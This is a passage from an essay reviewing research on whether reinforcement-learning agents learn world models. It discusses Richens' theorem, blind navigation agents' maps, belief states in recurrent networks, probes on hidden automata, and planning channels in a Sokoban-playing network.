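The theorem rules out the view that training gives a policy no information about its environment. Anyone who can test such a policy on enough goals could build an accurate simulator of the environment. This result is much stronger than the older representation theorems of decision theory, such as Leonard Savage's. Those theorems show that an agent with consistent preferences behaves as if it had certain beliefs, but the beliefs may be false. Richens and colleagues note that it may be possible to find beliefs that fit even an agent that acts purely at random. Their theorem assumes that the agent succeeds in the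 actual environment, so the probabilities it recovers must be close to the true ones.

Richens and colleagues also reply that the network activations of any sufficiently general agent must encode a world model, because the agent's policy is a function of those activations.

This is right if "the activations" means all the activations that the network would produce across all goals. On any one bet, though, the activations need to contain only the one bit that selects the first move. Only the weights stay the same from one bet to the next, and they could store the answers separately, as the table does. The theorem does not support the further claim that a probe would find the number 0.35 in a particular layer.

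A better reply is that there are too many goals for any network to store a separate answer to each. The environment with 20 states and 5 actions has more than 10¹⁸⁰ composite goals of depth three, even counting only those with two alternatives. If a network succeeded on a random sample of them, including many unlike any in its training, it would have to work out its answers from something the goals share. The environment's 2,000 transition probabilities are an obvious candidate.

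I find this argument more convincing than the theorem as evidence about what is inside a network, but it needs additional premises. The theorem sets no limit on the agent's size, and its proof relies on the agent's competence at only a small set of goals for each transition. Relying on so few goals makes the theorem mathematically stronger, but it also makes a lookup table more feasible. Even a compact network might store something other than the probabilities, such as estimates of how often it will succeed at common subtasks.

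The missing internal state matters less if believing something means having certain dispositions, as Schwitzgebel holds. A robot that makes the right bet for every k behaves in many ways as if it believed that the door opens about a third of the time. But it would lack other dispositions that go with this belief, such as being surprised if the door opened at every push.

### Policies with a single goal

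Most of the policies discussed so far have only one goal, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. It relies on changing the goal while keeping the environment fixed, and a policy trained on one reward usually has no goal input to change.

An agent's ordinary choices reveal little about how its environment works. If a robot has one chance to reach a room, it might either push a sticky door once or take a detour that works 20 per cent of the time. If it has learned to push, the door must open on at least 20 per cent of pushes, but the true figure could be 25 per cent or 95. Richens and colleagues compare working out the environment's dynamics from an agent's policy with inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to work out the agent's reward from its behaviour. A researcher needs to know the best policy in several environments to identify the reward fully, and the policy for several goals to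 identify the dynamics fully.

The policy in the corridor has one goal and only one real decision, so its success is even weaker evidence that it has a model of its environment. It might still have learned what its actions do, but the theorem gives no reason to expect that.

An agent trained on a single reward can face many different bets if its situation varies enough. If the detour's chance of working changed from day to day and a sign showed it to the robot, the chance at which the robot began to prefer the detour would reveal how often it expected the door to open. A policy trained on one reward in thousands of different mazes may face many choices like this. Richens and colleagues think that tasks other than their composite goals would probably also be enough to prove the result, but they leave identifying those tasks to later work.

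## Whether policies keep track of what they cannot see

The theorems don't cover most policies with a single goal, so researchers have to look inside such a policy to learn what it tracks. The best facts to look for are those the policy can't currently observe. If a policy receives a picture of a maze and a probe can decode a wall's position from the policy's activations, the probe may only be reading the picture in another form. But if the wall is out of sight, the probe must be reading something the network has kept.

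Tests involving hidden facts still need the usual controls. It also helps if no single earlier observation contained the fact, because having to work it out from many observations is a harder test. In the corridor, the agent only has to remember a cue it was shown.

### Navigation without sight

In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained agents that could sense only their own motion. Each episode starts at a random place in a digital copy of a real building. The agent receives a destination as coordinates relative to its starting point, for instance five metres north and two metres west. At each step it can move forward 25 centimetres, turn 10 degrees left or right, or stop. It always knows its position and heading relative to the start, but it has no camera or sense of touch, so it must infer that it has hit a wall from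 its position changing less than it should when it tries to move forward.

The network is a three-layer LSTM, a standard recurrent design, with a memory of 3,072 numbers and no component for building maps. Wijmans and colleagues trained it for about two billion steps in 483 scenes with PPO, a policy-gradient method that limits how far each update can change the policy. The agent earned reward for shortening the walking distance to its destination and for stopping there. Walking distance goes around walls, so the reward depended on the layout during training, but the agent never received the reward as an input. It also never had to predict its next observation, unlike the networks that researchers probed in 2026, which were trained to simulate Atari games.

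The blind agent reached its destination in 95.1 per cent of episodes in buildings it had never entered. Wijmans and colleagues measured efficiency by scoring each success as the length of the shortest possible path divided by the length of the agent's path, and each failure as zero. The agent averaged 62.9 per cent. They also tested a simple navigation rule that heads straight for the destination and follows any wall it hits until it gets past. Even with the direction to turn at each wall supplied, this rule scored only 46 per cent, although it always arrived. An earlier agent with a depth camera succeeded about as often as the blind agent but scored 83 per cent for efficiency.

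The same network learned something very different when Wijmans and colleagues trained it in a single building, with coordinates that stayed the same from one episode to the next. It followed nearly perfect shortest paths in that building, with an efficiency of 99 per cent, but failed in every episode in a new one. A table of directions would work just as well in the single building, but not across many buildings, where the same coordinates could be open floor in one and a wall in another.

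### What the blind agents remember

Wijmans and colleagues measured how far back the agent's memory reaches by rebuilding it from only the most recent observations. With one observation, the agent almost never succeeded. Its performance improved until the memory covered about 1,000 steps, over which the agent travels 89 metres on average. This figure is approximate because the network was never trained with a shortened memory. But the experiment shows that the agent's behaviour depends on events from hundreds of steps earlier, which rules out the direct-response claim for this policy.

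Some information in the memory is easy to decode. A linear probe detected whether the last move had caused a collision with 98 per cent accuracy, and a probe using only ten of the memory's 3,072 numbers reached 96 per cent. Wijmans and colleagues compare this with 50 per cent for random guessing, but that baseline would be too low if collisions are rare.

To test whether the agent's memory contained a map, researchers trained a second network, a decoder, to draw a floor plan of everything within 2.5 metres of the agent's path from its final memory. They scored each plan by dividing the area where it agreed with the true plan by the total area that either plan marked. The average score was 32.5 per cent. As a control, they led an untrained network along the same kind of path and trained a decoder on its memory. That decoder scored 12.5 per cent.

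This decoder is much more powerful than a linear probe, and it had learned what buildings usually look like. When the agent had walked along one wall, the decoder often drew a second, parallel wall to make a corridor. Some of the detail in the plans therefore came from the decoder, as Wijmans and colleagues acknowledge. But the control decoder could learn the same regularities about buildings, so the 20-point difference suggests that the agent had learned in training to keep layout information in a more usable form.

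In one experiment, they let an agent reach its destination, then gave its final memory to a second agent and sent that agent from the same starting point to the same destination. The second agent had the same design but was trained separately, and during that training it could learn to use such memories. Its efficiency was 85.0 per cent, compared with 62.9 per cent for the first agent.

The memory accounts for only part of this 22-point gain. Second agents with a blank memory, or with one from an untrained network, were about 13 points less efficient than those with a trained agent's memory. The scoring also left out episodes in which the first agent had failed, which favours the second agent.

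The transplanted memory was just as useful for going back from the destination to the start. Second agents also took shortcuts across places where the first agent had never been. These results are hard to explain if the memory contains only a chain of primed turns, since such a chain would lead along the old route in the old direction. However, the second agents had learned to read these memories, so their success, like a probe's, shows what information the memory contains but not whether the first agent used all of it.

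The memory is also selective. Wijmans and colleagues examined 216 episodes by hand and found that in 62 per cent of them the agent made at least one detour that led nowhere and came back. These loops averaged 101 steps. When they trained another network to recover the agent's past positions from its memory, that network made larger errors for positions on the loops than for the rest of the route. A defender of the reflexive account might expect this, because reward favours keeping only what affects later actions. But it also fits the informational account, on which an agent that needs a map to reach one place has little reason to record every dead end.

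Wijmans and colleagues found mixed evidence of maps when they applied their decoder to an agent with a depth camera. The untrained network's memory gave a better overlap score than the trained agent's (42.9 per cent against 40.1), but the trained agent's memory did better on a measure that gave equal weight to open and blocked areas (61.8 per cent against 53.1). They suggest that agents build maps only when training offers no easier solution. An agent with a camera can look again when it needs to know where a wall is, much as Brooks recommended for his robots. It might also keep a sparser record, such as which rooms connect, that this decoder would miss.

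### Beliefs about slot machines and mazes

A map records what an agent has worked out about a fixed layout. When observations leave the state of the environment uncertain, an ideal agent would track a belief state, which contains enough information to act optimally. Several studies have compared the internal states of recurrent networks with these ideal belief states.

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, used tasks simple enough for them to calculate the best possible behaviour. In one of these, the agent has 20 pulls on two slot machines whose chances of paying out are unknown and change with every episode. If every chance is equally likely at the start, a machine that has paid out on w of n pulls has an expected chance of

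(w + 1)/(n + 2)

so three wins and one loss give 4/6, or about 67 per cent. The number of wins and losses on each machine determines the whole belief state. An ideal agent has to remember only these four counts, although choosing well also means weighing the likely payout against the value of learning more about the other machine.

Mikulik and colleagues trained recurrent networks on four tasks of this kind by policy gradient, and on ten prediction tasks by supervised learning. The trained networks behaved almost exactly like the ideal agents. To compare the agents' internal states, the researchers trained a translator to turn one agent's state into the other's. They checked how close the translation was and whether the second agent, acting from the translated state, did as well as the first.

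Translating the network's state into the ideal agent's worked well. Translating in the other direction was less reliable, and the network sometimes produced noticeably worse outputs from a translated state. Mikulik and colleagues think this is because the network keeps distinctions that the ideal agent drops. In a coin-prediction task, for example, heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads give the same counts of heads and tails but may leave the network in different hidden states.

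The successful direction is weaker evidence than it seems. A network that stored every pull and its result, and worked out the counts only when choosing, would also pass that test. Mikulik and colleagues also found that on the slot-machine tasks, the hidden states of untrained networks often translated about as well as those of trained ones. A large random network tends to reach a different state after each history, and their translator, which had three hidden layers, could learn to extract the counts from those states. Mikulik and colleagues therefore also require the outputs to match, but a good policy's outputs will match the ideal agent's whether it computes the counts in advance or only when choosing. So the study shows that the networks learned to act on the right information, but not that they had reduced their history to a belief state.

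In *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, researchers in Liège trained five types of recurrent network by Q-learning on T-mazes and on a simulated mountain, where the agent senses only a noisy reading of its altitude. Throughout training, they estimated how many bits the hidden state and the belief state reveal about each other (their mutual information).

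In a T-maze with a corridor of length 50, the agent can be in any of 51 positions in either of two layouts. A perfect record of position and layout would contain log₂ 102, or about 6.67 bits. The best networks reached about 6.5 bits. Position alone can account for at most log₂ 51, or 5.67 bits, so if the estimate is accurate, these networks carried at least 0.8 bits of information about the layout, out of a possible 1. The researchers report that no network with less than 5 bits earned the maximum return. But a network could have 5 bits of information about its position and none about the layout, so this result is little evidence about memory for the cue.

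An agent can act well in this maze without counting its steps, since it can walk until it sees the junction. But Q-learning trains the network to estimate discounted future reward, which depends on how far the agent still has to walk. The Liège researchers note that estimating these values generally requires more information than acting well does, so a policy trained without estimating them might keep track of less.

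Mutual information and return tended to rise together, with a correlation of 0.82 in this maze and between 0.53 and 0.60 in the other four tasks. When the researchers added random quantities that had no bearing on reward, the networks' information about them fell during training but didn't disappear. With four such quantities in the T-maze, one type of network still carried more bits about them than about the maze, mainly because there was much more to know about them. The study is correlational because the researchers never changed a hidden state to see how the agent would act. Successful training could have raised both information and return without one causing the other.

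Animals face a similar problem, since they must often predict rewards from incomplete information. According to one theory in neuroscience, an animal first forms a belief about the hidden situation and then predicts reward from it. Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning*, argue that this is not the only possible solution. They report that a recurrent network can learn to estimate future reward in such tasks, and that belief-like representations emerged as it learned. Their result is about predicting reward, so it bears only indirectly on policies, which have to choose actions.

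### Steering a hidden machine

These studies mostly examined agents that had learned their tasks well, so they provide little evidence about how often training fails to produce tracking. In *When Does Reward Teach State?*, a July 2026 preprint, the independent researcher James Allchin studies this question in much simpler environments. Allchin trains agents to steer a hidden automaton, a machine with a few states that changes state each time it receives a symbol.

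In the parity task, the machine has two states, even and odd. The symbol 1 switches between them and the symbol 0 changes nothing. At each step, a coin flip determines whether the agent picks the next symbol or the environment picks one at random. The agent sees every symbol, whether it is in control, and how many steps remain, but never the machine's state. The agent earns a reward of 1 if the machine ends in the even state, and 0 otherwise.

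Allchin stresses that this is not a test of belief tracking, because the symbols so far determine the state exactly. The agent still has to compute the state, however, and a linear probe on the complete history would fail because no weighted sum of the symbols gives their parity. A network that tracks parity therefore meets Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's stricter condition for a learned world model. The corridor policy did not meet this condition when its input included the cue.

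The machines are simple enough for Allchin to calculate the best possible success rate. Let V(q, r) be the chance of success under the best play from state q with r steps left, let c be the chance that the agent is in control, and let δ(q, a) be the state that follows when the machine receives symbol a. Then

V(q, r) = c · maxₐ V(δ(q, a), r − 1) + (1 − c) · meanₐ V(δ(q, a), r − 1)

At the end, V is 1 in a rewarded state and 0 elsewhere. In the parity task, an agent that controls the last step can always produce an even result if it knows the current state. If the environment controls that step, the result is even half the time. The agent controls the last step half the time, so the best success rate is ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = 0.75. Allchin reports all rewards as a fraction of the best possible, so random play, which succeeds half the time, scores 0.67.

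He measures tracking by training a linear probe to predict the machine's true state from the features the policy uses to choose its action. The score is the probe's accuracy minus the accuracy of always guessing the most common state. He also trains the same kind of recurrent network (GRU) with the correct state as its label. It reached an accuracy of 1.00, even on sequences four times as long as those in training. If a policy with this network doesn't track the state, the cause is therefore not a lack of capacity.

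### Weak and strong training

In Allchin's second main task, the symbols spell out a binary number, and the agent earns reward if the final number is divisible by 3. Each new symbol doubles the number and adds 0 or 1, so a machine with three states can keep track of the remainder after division by 3.

This task tests the relay claim better than parity does, because in parity each state has one correct symbol. Allchin's formula implies that an optimal agent can always choose 0 when the remainder is 0 or 2, and 1 when it is 1. The agent must still distinguish remainders 0 and 2, even though the same action works for both. If the environment then picks a 1, a remainder of 0 becomes 1 and a remainder of 2 stays 2, and these require different actions at the next step. A network that stored only the currently correct action would therefore soon lose track of the remainder.

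Allchin compared two training methods, A2C and PPO. A2C is close to the plain policy-gradient update with a baseline. PPO, which Wijmans and colleagues also used, makes several limited updates from each batch of experience, and Allchin's version also has a better way of estimating which actions helped. He tried each method both with every action credited with the final result and with less credit given to earlier actions. The table shows averages over five training runs.

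| Training method and credit | Parity: reward | Parity: probe score | Remainder by 3: reward | Remainder by 3: probe score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random play | 0.67 | – | 0.48 | – |
| A2C, equal credit | 0.66 | +0.01 | 0.51 | +0.02 |
| A2C, less for earlier actions | 0.65 | +0.02 | 0.66 | +0.15 |
| PPO, equal credit | 0.79 | +0.13 | 0.96 | +0.34 |
| PPO, less for earlier actions | 0.80 | +0.20 | 0.80 | +0.21 |

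Policies trained with A2C and equal credit earned no more than random play, within the variation between runs, and the probe found almost nothing. Earnings and probe scores were both higher with PPO. For comparison, adding a training objective of predicting the true state gave probe scores of +0.28 on parity and +0.36 on remainders. PPO with equal credit came close to this on remainders but fell well short on parity.

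Longer training also helped, but only on one of the tasks. With five times as much training, A2C's reward on remainders by 3 rose from 0.51 to 0.95 and its probe score from +0.02 to +0.34. On parity it still did no better than random play. A researcher who probed only the remainder policy with less training could have wrongly concluded that this network does not learn to track the state when trained on reward.

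Larger divisors were harder. With a divisor of 11, PPO earned 0.46 of the best possible reward, and its probe score was 31 per cent of the score with the additional objective. With a divisor of 3, that percentage was 99.

Allchin proposes that parity is hard because reward depends little on early actions. Suppose a policy has not yet learned to respond to the symbols. If the environment controls even one later step, its random symbol makes the final state equally likely to be even or odd, whatever the agent did earlier. An early action can affect the chance of success only if the agent controls every remaining step. With ten steps left, that happens with probability (½)¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. Allchin does not present this as proof that learning must fail. A policy that has begun to respond to later symbols can avoid the problem, and the last few steps always provide some learning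 signal.

### Machines that never forget

In both tasks, no symbol sends two different states to the same next state. Allchin calls machines with this property permutation automata, because each symbol only rearranges the states. An early symbol therefore continues to affect the state however many others follow. In other machines, some symbols merge states. For example, if the state is just the last symbol, everything earlier is irrelevant and a short memory is enough.

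To test whether this difference predicts tracking, Allchin generated 153 new machines with three to seven states and trained five PPO policies on each. A machine counted as a failure if its probes achieved, on average, less than half of the possible improvement over guessing the most common state. Of the 103 permutation automata, 86 failed, compared with 20 of the 50 other machines. The same networks could represent the states of these machines when Allchin trained them with labels.

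The choice of probe made little difference. With a probe that had a hidden layer, 103 of the 106 failures remained failures. When Allchin lowered the threshold from half of the possible improvement to 30 per cent, about three quarters of the permutation automata still failed. But a network that failed could still have carried a fair amount of information about the state.

The 86 failures also cannot be used to estimate how often policies fail in general, because Allchin deliberately included many machines that he expected to be hard. Machines of that kind make up only about 1 per cent of suitable random machines. He also derived machines from real rules and records. The checksum rule for product barcodes was a permutation automaton, and a policy trained on it did not learn to track the state. The seven machines derived from records of business and hospital processes were not permutation automata,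 and policies learned all of them.

Most of the policies behind the 86 failures out of 103 were also bad at their task, so these failures support the reflexive account less strongly than they first seem to. Across all 106 failures, the median reward was 0.48 of the best possible, and only two machines reached 0.85. In this sample, a policy rarely did well without carrying the state in a form the probe could read. The study is therefore better evidence that reinforcement learning often fails to teach a task than that it often teaches the task without state tracking. The two exceptions show that high reward does not guarantee tracking.

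Small changes to the environment made tracking much easier to learn. When the task involved remainders after division by 5, PPO earned 0.50 of the best possible reward, with a probe score of +0.17. Allchin then added an extra symbol to each observation, which revealed the current state one time in ten and was random noise otherwise. The reward rose to 0.90 and the probe score to +0.38. The agent still had to track the state between these hints, but it no longer had to learn from the final reward alone that the state was worth tracking.

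### Whether the policy uses what it tracks

Some of Allchin's policies had the opposite problem. They had information about the machine's state in some form but didn't act well on it. In one task, where the agent earns reward if the sequence ends with 1000, the probe could read the state well, with a score of +0.62, but the policy earned only 41% of the best possible reward.

To test whether policies use the state, Allchin changed the activations along the direction that the probe associates with it, then checked whether the policy's preferred action became the correct one for the new state. In a similar task, where the sequence has to end with 101, this happened in 4 to 47 per cent of cases, depending on the training run. Equally large changes in a random direction had the predicted effect in 4 to 7 per cent. Of the five policies, all trained with the same method on the same task, three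 were more sensitive to the state direction than to a random one, while the other two were not and apparently did not respond to the decoded state.

The results were clearer for seven policies that Allchin had also trained to predict the true state. Changing the state direction had the predicted effect in 32 to 68 per cent of cases, compared with 0 to 21 per cent for random directions. Because these policies were trained on more than reward, they are weaker evidence about what reinforcement learning produces by itself.

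The older studies provide less evidence on this point. Wijmans and colleagues shortened their agents' memories and saw performance fall, but this removed everything the agents had learned more than a certain number of steps earlier, so it doesn't isolate the map's effect. A more specific test would move one wall in the agent's memory, leave the rest intact, and see whether the agent walked around a wall that wasn't there. Mikulik and colleagues did insert specific states, replacing their networks' hidden states with ones translated from the ideal agent, but this was the direction in which the match sometimes failed. They attribute the failures to the translation losing distinctions the network relied on. If so, the network was using its memory, but in a form that the ideal agent's four counts don't capture.

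## Whether policies work out consequences before they act

The agents in the last section had to keep track of things they couldn't see. In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player sees the whole board at every step and chance plays no part. The only thing the board doesn't show is what will happen next, so Sokoban is a good game for testing the strongest informational claim, that a policy works out possible futures before it acts.

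A Sokoban level is a small warehouse seen from above, with walls, four boxes and four targets. The player moves up, down, left or right, pushes a box by walking into it, and wins by getting every box onto a target. The player cannot pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there, and one careless push can make the level unsolvable.

### A memory shaped like the board

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained several kinds of network on Sokoban with a policy-gradient method and a baseline. The agent received most of its reward for finishing a level, a little for each box on a target, and a small penalty for every step. The most successful network had no component for predicting the next board.

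They called this network a DRC, for Deep Repeated ConvLSTM. It is recurrent, and its hidden state has the same layout as the board. In the version that later researchers studied most, each of three layers keeps a list of 32 numbers for every square. The numbers at the same position in every square's list form a channel. To update a square, a layer mainly reads that square and its eight neighbours, using small grids of weights called kernels, which are the same everywhere on the board. The network runs its three layers three times before each move, and each run is called a tick.

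After a billion training steps, the DRC solved 99 per cent of ordinary test levels. I2A, an agent with a built-in model for simulating what comes next, solved 84 per cent. The layout of the memory seems to matter, because a similar recurrent network with a flat hidden state solved only 74 per cent.

Guez and colleagues took what they called a "behaviourist approach" to planning. They tested whether an agent coped with new situations, learned from little data, and did better with more time before acting, without requiring any particular mechanism. The DRC did well on all three. Its performance fell by only 3.5 per cent on levels with seven boxes, although it had trained with four. Guez and colleagues also made trained agents stand still for up to ten steps before the first move. The DRC then solved about 5 per cent more levels of medium difficulty, while a simpler recurrent network without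 the board-shaped memory did not improve.

The picture of the board stays the same during those steps, so any improvement must come from changes in the hidden state. This rules out the direct-response claim for the DRC. But the experiment doesn't show what improves, and a defender of the relay claim could say that a slow chain of causes needs time to settle.

The DRC also gains extra time to compute without outside intervention. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own copy and noticed that the agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box. The circling seems to serve mainly as a way to wait, although each step reduces the agent's reward. Most of the circles begin in the first five steps of a level, and forcing the agent to stand still for six steps at the start removed about 75 per cent of these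 early ones. When the researchers replaced a circle with an equal number of steps standing still, the agent then followed the same path as before for at least 30 steps in at least 60 per cent of levels.

### Reading arrows off the squares

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, examined the internals of a DRC to find out what happens during the wait. They count an agent as planning if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts.

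Bush and colleagues guessed that a plan in Sokoban would consist of facts about single squares, and they defined two such facts. The first is the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, and the second is the direction in which it will next push a box off the square. Each has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never. The correct value depends on what the agent does later, so they could label a board only after the episode had finished.

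Bush and colleagues then trained linear probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on another 1,000. The smallest probe takes as input one layer's 32 numbers for a square and predicts that square's value. It has only 160 weights, too few to solve the puzzle by itself. Because the correct answer for most squares is "never", they calculated an F1 score for each of the five values and averaged the scores.

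Probes trained on the network's activations did far better than a baseline of the same kind of probe trained on the picture of the board. Adding the eight neighbouring squares to a probe's input helped the baseline considerably but hardly helped the probes on the activations, so the network seems to store each fact at the square it concerns.

The baseline is somewhat weak, since it was given at most nine squares. A picture of the complete board contains everything needed to solve the level, and the activations can't contain more information about the layout than that picture does. But whether a box will move left off a given square depends on walls and targets on the other side of the board. The network had evidently computed this and stored the answer at the corresponding square, in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

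In a 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues trained similar probes using harder levels. Their probe for box movements predicted over 90 per cent of pushes 50 steps in advance.

### Plans that improve before the first move

When each decoded direction is drawn as an arrow on its square, the arrows usually form routes from boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues call these arrows the agent's internal plan. To see how the plan develops, they made the agent stand still for five steps, which gave the network 15 extra ticks, and applied the probes after each tick. Averaged over 1,000 episodes, the arrows became steadily better predictions of what the agent later did.

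In individual levels, routes grew forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, often several at once. Some routes changed in ways that look like corrections of mistakes. In one level, the arrows first led a box down a short corridor, where it would have permanently blocked the agent from reaching another box. Within a few ticks, the arrows showed a longer route that avoided the corridor. In another, two boxes had routes to the same target until one route switched to a free target. These are selected examples from hand-designed levels, so they show what the network can do but not how often it does it.

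A more systematic test used corridors of different lengths. Each corridor has a target at its entrance and another box and target at its far end. The agent starts beside a box that it could push straight onto the nearer target, but this would seal off the corridor, so it has to move the box out of the way instead. If a route grows backwards from the far end by a few squares per tick, longer corridors should require more thinking time. At length 2, the agent solved at least half of the 80 levels without extra time. To do so at length 10, it had to stand still for two steps, and at length 14 for three. A simple habit of pushing nearby boxes onto nearby targets would not predict this pattern.

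Bush and colleagues also examined the network after every million steps of early training. Versions whose plans the probes could read well also gained more from extra thinking time. This correlation fits the idea that the network uses the time to improve its plan, but both measures could have improved because training was going well.

### Sending the agent the long way round

To test whether the plan guides action, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. In half of the levels, the agent has to walk along one of the routes to reach the part of the board that contains the boxes. In the other half, the routes are for moving a box. The agent normally takes the short route.

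A probe has 32 weights for each value it can predict, so adding the weights for "never" to a square's activations should make the network treat it as a square that the agent will not use. The researchers did this along part of the short route and added the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. They counted a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added random weights of similar size. They ran each version with five probes on 200 levels of each kind.

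| Layer | Agent's route, trained probe | Agent's route, random probe | Box's route, trained probe | Box's route, random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The trained probes were much more effective than the random ones, which still worked in about a third of cases in most conditions. The random probes' success varied widely from one set of weights to another, with standard deviations of up to 38 percentage points. Perhaps some disturbances along the short route make the agent avoid it regardless of what they represent in the network. If so, this effect also explains part of the trained probes' success.

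The effect of the interventions on the rest of the plan is more informative. In the examples Bush and colleagues show, they changed only a few squares, but after four steps the network had filled in arrows along the rest of the long route. If each arrow were a separate response to the picture of the board, changing one should not have altered the others.

In their 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues got weaker results when they tried to change single moves on hard levels. Changing the direction of a box worked in 49 per cent of cases on average, and in 83 per cent when they tried all three alternative directions and counted any success that didn't obviously trap the box. The probe could predict the agent's own direction fairly well, with an F1 score of 72 per cent, but the corresponding success rates for changing it were only 7 and 21 per cent. The plan for the boxes apparently determines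 most of what the agent does. This may explain why Bush and colleagues could steer their agent so easily, since it was choosing how to walk to the boxes and had nothing to push on the way.

### The plan in the hidden state

Probes and interventions can locate a plan without showing how the network makes it. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, therefore studied the weights of the network from 2024. They found that individual channels contain the plan, so it can be read without a probe. If a "box right" channel is strongly active at a square, the agent will push a box right when one is on that square.

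The researchers inspected all 96 channels by hand and labelled 59 of them as path channels. Twenty are for box movements, ten are for agent movements, and 29 combine several directions. Of the other 37 channels, eight mostly mark targets, eight pass on the next action, and 21 have no label because the researchers found no clear pattern in them.

Some path channels cover roughly the next 10 steps, and others cover moves 10 to 50 steps ahead. This lets the network plan two different pushes from the same square. If one box must go right from a square now and another must go down from it later, a long-term channel holds the later push. After the agent makes the first push, the later push moves to a short-term channel.

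To test their labels, Taufeeque and colleagues erased what a group of channels had carried over from the previous step and let the network recompute those channels from the current board. Doing this to the 59 path channels reduced the solve rate by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for the other 37. Because the groups differ in size, they also erased 37 randomly chosen path channels, which reduced it by 41.3 per cent. The network still saw the whole board at every step and could in principle have built a new plan each time, so the large drop shows that it depends on the plan it has already made.

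### Growing a route from both ends

The plan begins when kernels that respond to the picture of the board activate path channels near the boxes, the agent and the targets. Other kernels then extend these short pieces of path into routes.

Take one row of the board, and let R(x) be the activation of "push right" at column x. Leaving out most of the network's machinery, one update looks roughly like this:

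R′(x) = R(x) + f · R(x − 1) + b · R(x + 1) + e(x)

The positive weights f and b extend the route forwards and backwards, and e(x) is the contribution from what is on the board at that square. Suppose a box is at column 2 and a target is at column 6. The box needs pushes from columns 2, 3, 4 and 5. At first, only columns 2 and 5 are active, because column 2 holds the box and column 5 is next to the target. In one update, the forward weight activates column 3 and the backward weight activates column 4, which completes the route. The update also adds activation at columns 1 and 6, but negative contributions from the board cancel it.

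Similar kernels extend routes in the other directions, and some handle turns by letting "right" on one square activate "down" on the next. The turning kernels are weaker, so a route mostly continues straight until something blocks it.

Walls produce negative activations. When a route reaches a wall, the kernels that extended the route carry the negative value back along it, erasing the last few squares and allowing an alternative to grow. Taufeeque and colleagues describe a large level in which a route grows backwards from a target, takes a wrong turning, hits a wall and retreats to the junction. When they forced the activation at the wall to be positive, the route didn't retreat, and the network planned to push the box straight through the wall. They repeated this on 512 levels, intervening when a route had begun to retreat. The change prevented the retreat in 85 per cent of cases in long-term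 channels and 49 per cent in short-term ones, where negative values also have other functions.

If two routes for the same box remain, the short-term channels for different directions suppress each other at the squares where they conflict, and only the stronger one stays active. In a level with two equally good routes, cutting the connections between the "down" and "right" channels left both routes active.

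Knowing the mechanism also helped Taufeeque and colleagues repair it. The original network was trained on 10 by 10 boards and failed on winding levels of 16 by 16 squares or more. They found that activations faded as a route grew longer. When they multiplied the weights that maintain and extend the plan by 1.2, the network could solve such levels up to 25 by 25 without further training.

The researchers checked four more networks, each trained from a different random starting point. All four had path channels and kernels for extending routes in both directions, and most had the clear pattern of mutual suppression. The researchers found these channels with an automatic method that matched their own labels only moderately well on the original network, with an F1 score of 73.7 per cent for the path channels of boxes and the agent.

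The agent sometimes pushes one box part of the way, works on another and then returns to the first, which saves walking. Taufeeque and colleagues don't know how the network determines when to switch. Moving the agent by one square or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle can also change which plan the network selects, for no apparent reason.

### A plan made of dispositions

Everything the probes decode is about the agent's own future behaviour. An active "push right" channel means that if a box is on this square, the agent will push it right. That is a disposition to act, much like a stimulus-response rule. A defender of the reflexive account could therefore accept every result so far. On that account, the plan is a list of dispositions, and editing it changes behaviour for the same reason that swapping the beads in Michie's matchboxes would change how his machine played.

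This describes the finished plan well, but not how the network made it. In Michie's machine, rewards put the beads in the boxes, whereas a trained DRC has fixed weights and produces a new list within a few ticks for a level it has never seen. No reward strengthened the rule "push right from this square in this level". The right rule for each square has to come from something general, which in the DRC is the kernels.

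The kernels encode what actions do. "Push right" activates the square to the right because that is where the box will be after the push, and the kernels for the other directions are shifted accordingly. Another kernel, which connects two kinds of path channel, copies "box down" into "agent down" one square higher, because an agent has to stand above a box to push it down. These facts hold in every level, so training can store them in the weights. The network applies them to squares that no box has reached yet and uses the result to choose its next move.

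Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider require a world model to have an internal update that matches the effect of an action. The kernels partly meet this condition because they update the position of one box along one route. They don't produce a description of the whole board after each push, and Taufeeque and colleagues claim only that the kernels represent part of a transition model.

Bush and colleagues also answer the objection with levels that contain boxes and targets but no agent. The probes still decoded routes from the boxes to the targets, and these couldn't be forecasts of the agent's actions because there was no agent. A defender of dispositions can reply that a disposition can exist even when it can't be exercised, as a vase remains fragile when nobody can reach it. In some of these levels, the routes also disappeared after many steps, which nobody has explained. The kernels are stronger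 evidence because they show how the network constructs the routes.

It is less clear how much the DRC had to learn in training, because its designers gave it a memory with one place for every square of the board. They also made it update each place mainly from the neighbouring places, using the same weights everywhere. The network therefore never had to learn which squares are next to each other, and information in its memory tends to spread from one square to the next, as boxes move on the board.

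The network still had to learn which direction each channel stands for. A three-by-three kernel can connect a square to itself or to any of its eight neighbours, and nothing in the design links the action "right" to a shift to the right. It also had to learn the negative signals at walls, the offset between agent and box, and the competition between routes. So the network learned how actions change positions, but the layout made this much easier than learning it from nothing.

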